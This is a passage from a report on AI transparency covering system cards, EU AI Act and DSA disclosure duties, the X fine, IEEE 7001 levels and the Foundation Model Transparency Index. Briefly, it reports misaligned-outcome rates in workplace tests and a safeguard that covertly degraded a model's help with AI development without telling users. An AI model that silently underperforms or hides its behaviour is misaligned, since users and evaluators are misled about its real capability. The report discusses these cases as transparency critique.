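Outside researchers can collect this scattered information and organize it by product. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about their models, while the AI Agent Index, a catalog hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes agents that people can use. Its Gemini entry includes facts that a model's safety report might omit, such as how website owners can recognize the agent's web crawlers and which standards the agent uses to work with other companies' software.

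The entry links to a source for each point and to an archived copy, so readers can still check the original if a company edits its page. Under standards for working with other software, it lists "None found" and notes that Google launched two such protocols but the Gemini apps do not support them. Without this note, "None found" could mean either that a feature is missing or that nobody has documented it.

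The entry also places company statements beside outside reporting. It records that Gemini obeys robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that crawlers should avoid. It also cites a news article in which a Google DeepMind executive acknowledged that Google still trains on data from sites that had "asked to be ignored". Both statements could be true if they concern different crawlers or uses of the data, but someone who saw only the first would probably get the wrong impression.

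Even this entry uses facts about a model where facts about the product are missing. Its section on safety measures relies on Google's disclosures about Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, including that the model was trained to recognize high-stakes actions. Google's index of model cards lists Computer Use as a separate model. Users of the Gemini app would need to know when the app uses that model to know when these measures apply.

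### Reasons for withholding information, and the replies

Developers may decide that a model is not powerful enough to need a safety report. Fortune reports that OpenAI gave this reason for not releasing one for GPT-4.1, which it described as "not a frontier model". The argument is reasonable for dangers that depend on capability, such as help designing weapons. It is weaker for products, because a modest model with access to someone's bank account can still make unauthorized payments. Older models also remain in use inside new products, so anyone who wanted to check how Fable 5 answered biology questions would have needed documentation for Opus 4.8.

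After Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson said that a fuller safety report would appear "once per model family". An AI governance expert quoted by Fortune replied that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model. OpenAI's workplace tests provide some support for this. Without the confirmation policy, the three models sold under the GPT-5.6 name had overall rates of misaligned outcomes between 13.5 and 19.7 percent, so one report on the family would have hidden the difference between them.

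Companies can also argue that some information is dangerous to publish. The White House commitments asked companies to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that disclosure was responsible. That exception could cover the exploit details that Sidhpurwala and colleagues would also keep from the public. It is much harder to apply to a plain list of components or to a statement of which safeguards were active in a test.

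Samadi replies that readers should be able to trace a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the measures that reduce the risk, and finally to the risk that remains. Otherwise they get the company's judgment "with only partial traceability to the decision record". OpenAI's figures on the confirmation policy come close to this standard because they include rates before and after the safeguard. Its section on jailbreaks falls short because it gives no figure to support the claim that classifiers and other safeguards make jailbreaks "much more difficult".

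Anthropic's original system card for Fable 5, dated June 9, 2026, described safeguards that made the model less effective at helping to build advanced language models, according to a passage copied by a commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread. Anthropic said it added them because recent models could speed up their own development and it did not want to help the developers most willing to break its terms of service. Unlike the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, these "will not be visible to the user".

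Anthropic had therefore disclosed that the safeguard existed but not when it was acting. An engineer who got a poor answer about training software could not have known whether the model could do no better or the safeguard had intervened. Someone comparing Fable 5 with a rival model on such tasks would have had the same problem and might have published a misleading score for Fable 5.

Two days later, Anthropic changed its approach. An earlier version of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had described the initial safeguards, according to the card's changelog. According to a fuller copy of the changelog from Anthropic, the new safeguard switches the conversation to an Opus model and no longer differs in kind from Fable 5's other safeguards. The original passage had contrasted the hidden safeguard with the visible ones, so this change implies that users can now see when the safeguard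 acts. Anthropic kept the restriction, so it evidently did not need secrecy to enforce it.

Anthropic still did not disclose the model's number of parameters, architecture, training data or training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release. Those facts belong mainly to ISO's model and dataset levels. A customer who wanted to know why Fable 5 had refused a request would usually learn more from a record of which safeguard acted and which model wrote the reply.

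## What the law requires to be disclosed about a system

The companies behind these system cards chose most of the contents, but European Union law requires certain disclosures and specifies who must receive them. The most detailed description of a system is for regulators, and the requirement to write it has not yet taken effect.

That duty comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which bans some AI practices and allows *high-risk* systems only if they meet detailed requirements. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. The National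 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) records that this amending law entered into force six days before the original date. According to the law's preamble, the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

| Recipient | Provision | Content | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical file on the whole system | Not yet: December 2027 or August 2028 |
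| Regulators and deployers | AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs | Not yet: same dates |
| Deployers | AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for use | Not yet: same dates |
| Regulators and companies that build on a model | AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation of general-purpose models | Applies |
| Users and the public | AI Act, Article 50 | Notices, labels and machine-readable marks | Applies |
| Platform users | Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Main parameters of recommender systems | Applies |
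| Affected individuals | General Data Protection Regulation, Article 15 | The logic of an automated decision | Applies |

The AI Act calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a company that has someone else build a system and then sells it under its own name. "Developer" has that wider meaning below.

### What regulators will receive

Article 11 requires the developer of a high-risk system to prepare a technical file for national authorities and notified bodies, which are organizations approved to check products against EU rules. *Annex IV*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, lists what the file must contain. AI Cards, described earlier, summarize this file.

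The developer must describe the system's architecture and explain "how software components build on or feed into each other", which comes close to this report's definition of system-level transparency. For a hiring tool that uses other firms' services to process résumés and recommendation letters, the file would have to show how the services' outputs reach the final decision and how the developer used, integrated or modified those services. The file must also state what the system is designed to optimize for and the relevance of its parameters, which would probably cover the weights in a scoring formula. Other required items include the reasons for the main design choices, the test reports, and the changes the developer has made over the system's life.

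The architecture item mentions only software. A separate item covers people by requiring the developer to describe the human oversight the system needs. The developer could do this fully without revealing how often reviewers overrule the software.

Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to provide. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can obtain documents through the authority that supervises the system, but a rejected job applicant cannot.

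Article 12 also requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically while they operate, so that someone can later identify risky situations and monitor how the system performs. In Creel's terms, the technical file provides structural transparency and the logs provide some run transparency. The amount of run transparency depends on the developer, because the Article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits.

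Many systems may never need a technical file. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, one unit sold in time exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without a technical file. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Developers often retrain models or adjust weights without changing the components, and the preamble does not specify when this alters the design enough to end the exemption.

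Social media feeds are not on the list of high-risk uses, so the operator of the imaginary feed won't need an Annex IV file even in 2028. Regulators learn about feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, reduce them and pay for an independent audit.

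Where AI is part of such a platform, the Omnibus also gives the Commission powers under the AI Act, and the Commission is to start from the DSA assessments and audits. But the preamble allows information obtained under one law to be used in enforcing the other only if the company agrees. If the Commission learns in a DSA investigation how a feed's components interact, it might have to ask for the same information again under the AI Act.

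### What deployers will receive

Under *Article 13* of the EU AI Act, a company that buys a high-risk system must get instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must give the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and what could reduce it, known risks, human oversight measures, maintenance needs and, where relevant, a way to collect and interpret the logs. When appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people, as a model card does.

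The word "correct" matters because most of the definitions of transparency compared earlier did not explicitly require honesty. But unlike Annex IV, the list has no item on architecture. An employer will learn how accurate the hiring tool is, but may not learn that one supplier's model scores the résumé and another's scores the letters. If the tool starts rejecting good candidates, the employer might detect this from the logs but would have to ask the developer which component is at fault.

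The omission is defensible because most employers could do little with an architecture diagram, and the developer has an interest in keeping it from customers who also buy from competitors. But it leaves the deployer, who sees the system at work every day, with less information about the system's components than an authority that may never read the file.

### What users and the public receive

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* divides the article's duties between developers and deployers.

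Developers must make sure people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Developers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. This rule does not cover, for example, source code or output that only other machines will process. Systems sold before August 2 had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule.

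Deployers must label deepfakes by the time someone first sees them, and they cannot rely on the developer's hidden mark, since viewers would need a tool to find it. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor controls the publication. A spell-check does not count as review. If a system recognizes emotions or sorts people by biometric traits, deployers must tell anyone exposed to it that it is operating, but this duty does not require them to disclose its purpose.

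The Commission describes its voluntary code of practice on marking and labeling as addressing duties "at the system level". The phrase distinguishes these duties from those on models and does not imply a duty to disclose how a system works. A chatbot can comply fully with Article 50 without its user knowing anything about the system prompt, the filters or which model is answering. The notice duty does not apply to a feed's ranking models, because they work in the background and do not converse with anyone.

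Under Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that uses a recommender system, such as one that ranks a feed, must set out the system's main parameters in its terms and conditions, in plain language. It must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change the parameters. The duty has applied to most platforms since February 2024 and to the largest ones since 2023.

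For the imaginary feed, the terms would have to state that comments count for more than likes and explain why, but they would not have to give the weight of 3. When the company cut that weight to 1, comments and likes counted equally, so the old statement would be wrong until someone rewrote it. The author of post A could learn about the change by comparing the two versions of the terms.

Article 38 also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. In the Netherlands, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over this option, and Meta had to introduce a new interface for Facebook and Instagram there. In *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, Fabbri (2026) notes that Meta gave the court no technical explanation of its original design at the first hearing.

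### What an individual can demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In a 2025 case about a phone contract worth €10 a month, the EU's highest court explained what this right requires.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain the assessment. The court that had to enforce this ruling did not know what the company should disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes the answer.

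The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It could do this by showing how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible to the person concerned. The Court thus requires an explanation suited to the recipient, much as the IEEE draft does, so publishing a feed's source code would fail its test.

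The ruling also limits secrecy. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law may not contain a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. If a European company had used a scoring tool like COMPAS, the authority or a court would have had to assess its trade-secret claim.

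Two companies contributed to the decision. One calculated the score and the other refused the contract. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains why the first company could not simply pass responsibility to the second. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the same court had held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

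The scoring company may still be unable to provide some of the explanation. Suppose it gives a customer a score of 540 and the phone operator requires 600. To tell the customer what would have changed the outcome, someone has to know both how income affects the score and what threshold the operator set.

Telling someone what would have changed the result can also be accurate and useful while revealing little about the system. "With €300 more in monthly income, you would have been accepted" could come from testing the whole system from the outside, as LIME does. The duty to describe the procedure requires more, but it concerns one person's data and need not cover every component.

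The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refused contract. The person who wrote post A would have trouble arguing that a lower place in a feed has such an effect, but a shop owner who had lost most of their customers that way would have a better case.

### When one company's model is inside another's product

The AI Act regulates systems and general-purpose models separately. Its scope clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies that put AI systems on the market or into service and companies that put general-purpose AI models on the market. A general-purpose model, such as the language model in a chatbot, can perform many different tasks.

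Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Under Article 53, they must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), give information about the model to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 50, by contrast, does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

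The travel company in the earlier example runs its chatbot on a model rented from OpenAI. OpenAI must document the model for the AI Office and for the travel company. The travel company must tell customers that they are talking to AI and make sure that the chatbot's output is marked. An unauthorized purchase could result from the way the company's prompt and payment service work together with OpenAI's model and filters. But the AI Act doesn't require anyone to describe this interaction to customers or a regulator, because selling train tickets is not a high-risk use.

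According to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must describe, "where applicable", how software components feed into each other. That clause could cover the filters OpenAI supplies with its model, but not a prompt that OpenAI has never seen.

If the product is high-risk, its developer must produce the full Annex IV file and will need facts from its suppliers. The Omnibus revises two rules meant to help the developer get them. The first requires the developer and each supplier to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The developer and supplier negotiate the details, so a small developer that depends on a large supplier may have trouble getting everything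 it needs.

The second rule applies when a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to screen job applicants. That company becomes legally responsible for the system. The original developer must give it sufficient technical documentation, tell it about the system's known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. But the original developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough. The exception is reasonable because a developer should not have to support uses it has ruled out, but it means that the company with the least information about the system may have to document it alone.

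The Omnibus introduces fines for breaching either rule. But both rules are in the postponed part of the Act, so until December 2027 a developer who wants more than Article 53 provides has to rely on ordinary contracts.

Supervision is divided too. The AI Office generally supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both, so it would supervise ChatGPT as well as the model inside it. For the travel company's chatbot, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the product. An investigation into the unauthorized purchase could need documents from both.

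### Public registers in Britain and safety reports in California

In the United Kingdom, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies to deployers. It is a template that government bodies fill in and publish for algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with people. A record begins with a plain summary of what the tool does and why the body uses it. More detailed fields cover who is responsible, how the tool fits into the decision process, what people do with its output, which models and data it uses, and its risks. The record therefore describes the model as part of a procedure. Anyone can read it, whereas an Annex IV file goes only to authorities. Government policy makes the standard mandatory for central government departments, but the standard does not bind private companies.

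California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release a new model of this size, they must publish a report covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also publish their approach to catastrophic risks and summarize their assessments of those risks. The law allows the report to be part of a larger document such as a "system card" or "model card", so the statute now uses "system card" in its newer sense of a safety report. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under these provisions, however many people use the product.

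### The decision against X

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X, formerly Twitter, €120 million. It was the first time the EU had found a company in breach of the DSA, as Chan reported in *EU fines Elon Musk’s X 120 million euros*. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) holds Elon Musk personally responsible, together with X's Irish company and two holding companies above it. The Commission found three breaches, two of which concerned access to information.

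The first of these was X's advertising repository, a database where the public should be able to look up who paid for an advertisement and whom it targeted. Fabbri describes the obstacles to using it. A user had to choose one country, one advertiser and a period before searching, so nobody could find a campaign without already knowing who ran it. Each report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if it was empty, because the search tool made the browser check for a result 100 times at two-second intervals. A study of French users found that the repository contained only 58 percent of the advertisements they had seen.

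X also kept researchers from public data that the DSA entitles them to use. It approved no applications before January 26, 2024, and by May of that year it had rejected 95.8 percent of applications. It rejected some applicants only because they were based outside the EU, although they were studying risks within it. Approved researchers could retrieve a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's former academic program had allowed. The Commission considered scraping, the automated copying of public pages, necessary for research into how X's recommender systems work, but X's terms banned it.

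The remaining breach was deceptive design. Twitter had given blue checkmarks to accounts whose identity it had confirmed. X sold them to subscribers but kept the old appearance, and its human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. Subscribers' replies also ranked higher. To find out what the checkmark meant, a reader had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page. This breach is the closest of the three to system-level transparency, because the deception involved the connection between a payment, a badge and a ranking rule. According to *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*, on the blog EU Law Radar, this breach accounted for €45 million of the fine, compared with €40 million for researchers' access and €35 million for the repository.

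X argued that its repository was searchable and reliable and that the Commission had given too little guidance. The Commission rejected both arguments. Under the Commission's reasoning, a company that provides a repository, an application form and a help page, as X did, can still break the law if people cannot realistically use them.

None of the three breaches concerned Article 27. The Commission had asked X about it in its first formal request for information, in October 2023, but the decision contains no finding on whether X had described its recommender system properly. Fabbri points out that the breaches the Commission did find were largely visible from outside the company, through trial searches and rejected applications. Checking a description of a ranking system would require internal evidence or much better access for researchers.

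The Commission was slow to disclose its own reasoning. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision in January 2026. The Commission published it months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that X had promised to improve search and speed up responses in its repository, give eligible researchers free data, and lift its contractual ban on scraping for them. X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes, after which an outside auditor will check them. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit measures. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

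## Criteria and scores for how much is disclosed

The European Commission could fine X for particular breaches without deciding how transparent the company was overall, but comparing two systems or following an industry from year to year requires a common scale. IEEE 7001, the standard on autonomous systems, grades the information available to each group of stakeholders. The scorecard by Gursoy and Kakadiaris grades a system's accountability, including insurance and operator training. The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts what companies tell the public about their leading models and their practices.

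### Levels for each group of stakeholders

Transparency is not a physical quantity like energy consumption, so the drafters of IEEE 7001 had to find something that an assessor could test. Winfield and colleagues explain that thresholds can be set between the case where investigators can discover nothing about an accident's causes and the case where they can reconstruct a detailed timeline. The drafters therefore wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for each of the five stakeholder groups. Each level requires a particular property, such as a user manual or a data log, and the assessor only decides whether that property is demonstrably present.

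| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and replays the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualization or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
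| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualize the log |

These are shortened versions of the draft levels, worded for robots. The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot that fails level 3 cannot reach level 4. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer may offer the level 2 simulation instead of the level 1 manual.

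The draft set level 1 at what well-designed systems already had in 2021 or could easily add. The higher levels were deliberately demanding, and some required techniques that researchers were still developing, such as answering "what if" questions. Language models have since made fluent answers easy to produce, so a question-answering function is now weaker evidence of transparency. The draft's definition requires the answers to be honest, but an assessor could not confirm this from the function's presence alone.

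Designers can also use the levels before a system exists, by writing a *System Transparency Specification* that sets the levels it should reach. A *System Transparency Assessment* establishes which levels an existing system reaches. In the example specification, an imaginary company planning a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals chooses level 3 for accident investigators. It decides against levels 4 and 5 because the robot will have few behaviors and will not learn. That reason would not apply to a feed that retrains its models every hour. Writing down the reason for leaving out a level is useful because other people can then challenge it.

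The standard does not specify how much transparency is enough. Winfield and colleagues recommend basing that decision on an ethical risk assessment, a structured review of the harms a system could cause. They expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels of transparency.

Their example of an assessment is RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot that runs over the internet.

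| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents, which covers risks such as addiction and over-trust, and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy-safety certificate and a description of how the maker validated the system |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log |
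| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

An earlier risk assessment found that the bear had no data log and recommended adding one. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker followed this advice.

The results show gaps that a statement of compliance alone would hide. Warnings about data collection come above level 1 on the scale for the general public, so a visiting child's parents would be told that the bear is a robot but might not learn that it has a camera. The evidence for lawyers also looks incomplete. The bear's assessment mentions only the risk assessment, but in the vacuum-cleaner example level 1 for lawyers is a certified quality-management system, and for most groups each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

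### The ranking service on two of the scales

These levels must be adapted somewhat for the imaginary feed, because a feed has no surroundings or moving parts. Suppose the operator publishes the short record shown earlier and adds a button labeled "Why am I seeing this?" The operator also keeps a time-stamped log, in its own format, of the candidate posts, predictions, weights, final order and taps.

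For users, the feed reaches level 1 if the public record counts as a manual. The record lists the components in order and explains what happens to flagged posts, so an assessor could reasonably accept it. The feed fails level 2 because it has no simulation, although the walkthrough that Procope and colleagues proposed would provide one. The button meets level 3 for people who scroll through the feed, but it doesn't help the person who wrote post A, who wants to know why fewer people are seeing the post. The feed doesn't reach level 4 because nobody can query it to find out what would happen if the post no longer ended in a question.

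The system meets levels 1 and 3 for readers but only level 1 for authors. The scale treats users as one group, so the assessor would have to report the two results separately. The button can also meet level 3 with an answer that stays the same when the company changes a weight, such as "You often comment on posts like this".

For accident investigators, the closest equivalent to an accident might be a shop's posts suddenly no longer reaching customers. The log records what people saw on their screens and the system's inputs and outputs, so the feed reaches level 2. It fails level 3 because the log is not in a standard format. The predictions and weights are the reasons for each ranking decision, as level 4 requires, but the levels are cumulative, so the feed stays at level 2.

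RoboTED is also at level 2 for investigators, although its log does not have to contain any reasons. Someone investigating the shop's problem would probably prefer reasons in an unusual format to a standard log without them. The operator may also have no standard to follow. Winfield and colleagues noted in 2021 that none existed for robots in general.

### A scorecard of 56 criteria

The system card by Gursoy and Kakadiaris presents the results of an audit against 56 criteria. The criteria are arranged in a grid whose rows are data, model, code and system. The columns are *development* (records of how people built and use the system), *assessment* (its measured qualities), *mitigation* (ways to prevent or correct problems) and *assurance* (guarantees about the software and its use).

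| | Development | Assessment | Mitigation | Assurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Model | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Code | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| System | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 56 |

The system row is the largest. Its 17 criteria are:

- Development: documentation of the whole development process, and maintenance plans
- Assessment: public awareness of the system, risks to people's rights, training for operators, and accuracy
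- Mitigation: monitoring of fairness, monitoring of performance, human oversight, remedies for harm, a feedback channel, and security
- Assurance: operational logs, a match between actual and intended use, documented acceptance criteria, liability insurance, and a risk rating from an independent agency

None of the 17 criteria directly concerns how the components connect. The closest criterion, in the code row, covers documentation of how pieces of code relate to each other. An auditor could give the feed good marks across the whole system row without recording that a formula combines three predictions.

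Many of the criteria measure conduct more than disclosure. A system that nobody can overrule fails the criterion for human oversight, even if its operator openly admits this. An operator who shows everything to the auditor and very little to the public could score well on most of the criteria. The card is therefore more useful to a bank's regulator than to a customer who wants to know what the bank has published.

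Gursoy and Kakadiaris drew the criteria from a literature review and then asked a focus group to criticize them. Its members came from universities, industry and government, had expertise in law, public policy and technology, and already served as the project's advisory board. Afterward, each member assessed whether the criteria in each of the 16 cells were essential and whether they covered every critical concern. The researchers discussed the answers with the members and revised the list again.

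This process is a reasonable test of whether the list covers the right subjects, but not of whether two auditors would give the same system the same marks. The auditor can mark each criterion as satisfactory or not, or use a scale such as poor to excellent. Gursoy and Kakadiaris left to later work both the guidelines for choosing a mark and the use of the benchmark on real systems.

Without guidelines, auditors could defend different marks for the same evidence. In the feed, for example, human reviewers reverse 8 percent of the classifier's removals. One auditor might take this as evidence that oversight works, while another might suspect that the reviewers usually defer to the classifier.

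The finished card is a chart of four concentric circles, one for each column, divided into quarters, one for each row. Each criterion is an arc, colored on a scale from red (worst) to green (best). Gursoy and Kakadiaris do not add up the results because, they argue, reducing them to one score, or to a pass or fail, is not feasible without considering the system's social and legal context.

The paper also limits the benchmark's scope. The benchmark suits systems that learn from labeled examples, as the feed's predictors do, but not systems made only of hand-written rules. The paper gives product recommendations as an example of a less critical decision that may not need such an extensive audit, and many operators would probably say the same of a feed.

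### One hundred indicators and a total

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives each company a single score. A *foundation model* is roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose model. The index breaks transparency down into 100 indicators that were meant to be "concrete, specific, and decidable", and a company earns one point or none for each.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines each indicator by a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of sufficient disclosure. Its 34 *upstream* indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labor and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 *downstream* indicators cover the model's use, the company's policies and monitoring after release.

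A few indicators concern products. For example, a company earns a point if it publishes the default system prompt for at least one distribution channel, and another if it discloses how its own products resist attacks. None of the 100 indicators covers how a product's router, filters, tools and model work together. A company could therefore score 100 without providing system-level transparency in the default sense used here.

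The scoring in 2025 worked as follows:

1. Each participating company chose its flagship model in consultation with the researchers and had four weeks, or up to six on request, to write a report addressing all 100 indicators. For six companies that did not take part, the researchers compiled a report from public sources.
2. Two researchers scored every indicator independently.
3. They discussed any disagreements until they reached a joint decision.
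4. The company received its scores and could contest them, clarify its answers or disclose more.
5. The researchers settled the final scores and published the reports.

The two scorers agreed on 89.4 percent of 1,300 decisions. If they had awarded points at random, at the rate companies finally earned them, they would have agreed just over half the time. The discussions with companies affected the results more, raising the average score by 9.7 points.

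| Edition | Companies | Average | Lowest and highest | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 and 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 and 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 and 95 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

In 2025, IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. Companies were most open about subjects that help them sell a product or limit their liability. On average, they earned 69 percent of the points for acceptable-use policies, but 25 percent for data on how people use their models and 15 percent for basic properties of the training data. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities at release, but only four published evaluations of its risks.

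Publishing a model's parameters did not guarantee a high score. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba published theirs and scored 32, 31 and 26. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against assuming that a company is transparent because it releases open models.

Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it. IBM shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million, and the developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. The same disclosures might harm those developers more, because their competitors would have more to gain from the information.

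The 2025 edition still seems to be the latest as of December 2026. Its scores are for models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced. A separate study by Partnership on AI partly overlaps with the Index. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the study reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to measure how well 13 developers document the effects of their models after release. Its results do not extend the Index's series of averages.

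### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret

About 11 of the 17 points that the overall average lost between the 2024 and 2025 editions come from the change in which companies were scored. For the nine companies in both editions, the average calculated from their published scores fell 6 points, from about 55 to about 49. The five companies scored only in 2024 averaged about 63, and the four scored only in 2025 averaged 21.5.

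Even the 6-point fall combines very different changes. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. Mistral lost 37, Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. The other four companies lost between 2 and 9 points.

The indicators also changed: nine stayed the same, 36 were revised, and 55 were new. Some became harder to meet. A company could previously earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimized for late in training. Others became easier. For example, companies had to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. A lower score may therefore mean that a company disclosed less, or that it disclosed the same amount and faced a stricter test.

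Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also records that the share of contacted companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74 percent to 30 percent. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

The earlier rise from 37 to 58 is easier to interpret in one respect, because the indicators stayed the same. But *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024), by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, used reports from the companies instead of the researchers' own internet searches. Information that companies disclosed for the first time through this process added 14.2 points to the average. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75 with the same model. The public did learn new facts about that model, so the gain was not simply an artifact of the new method. But it depended on the company's willingness to answer a questionnaire.

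The researchers accept that the editions are not fully comparable. Stanford HAI's article mentions the change in criteria when it reports the fall, and Wan and colleagues list the different companies, indicators and reporting methods as possible causes. Bommasani and colleagues had already defended revising an index over time. They pointed to the Human Development Index, which people still trust even though its creators changed it several times, largely in response to academic criticism.

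Wan and colleagues also compared what the same companies disclosed on the same subjects over time. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta had previously stated how many processors it used for training but in 2025 gave only their type and total running time. These are only examples, but they are better evidence of growing secrecy than the averages are. Together with the gains at IBM and Writer, they support the conclusion that several prominent developers stopped publishing certain facts while a few smaller or business-focused ones published more, which is a narrower claim than a general decline in transparency.

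### What a total hides

Every indicator is worth one point, whatever its importance. In 2025, all 13 companies earned a point for publishing their terms of use. Disclosing how far training data overlapped with test questions was also worth one point, and no company did it. Subjects with more indicators count for more in the total, so data acquisition, with 12, counts four times as much as organizational accountability, with three. Readers can apply their own weights because the researchers publish the full reports and the results by subject, but most people who see a ranking will see only the total.

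The Index also scores companies instead of systems. Wan and colleagues chose this because companies make the decisions that shape the technology, while most measurement in AI concerns only the technology. In 2025 they added indicators such as organization charts and whistleblower protection. These are good reasons to score companies, but the choice limits what readers can learn about a product from the score. A company with ten chatbots can earn the point for system prompts by publishing one of them. A travel company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model does not appear in the Index. Customers who want to know about a particular product need something closer to the AI Agent Index.

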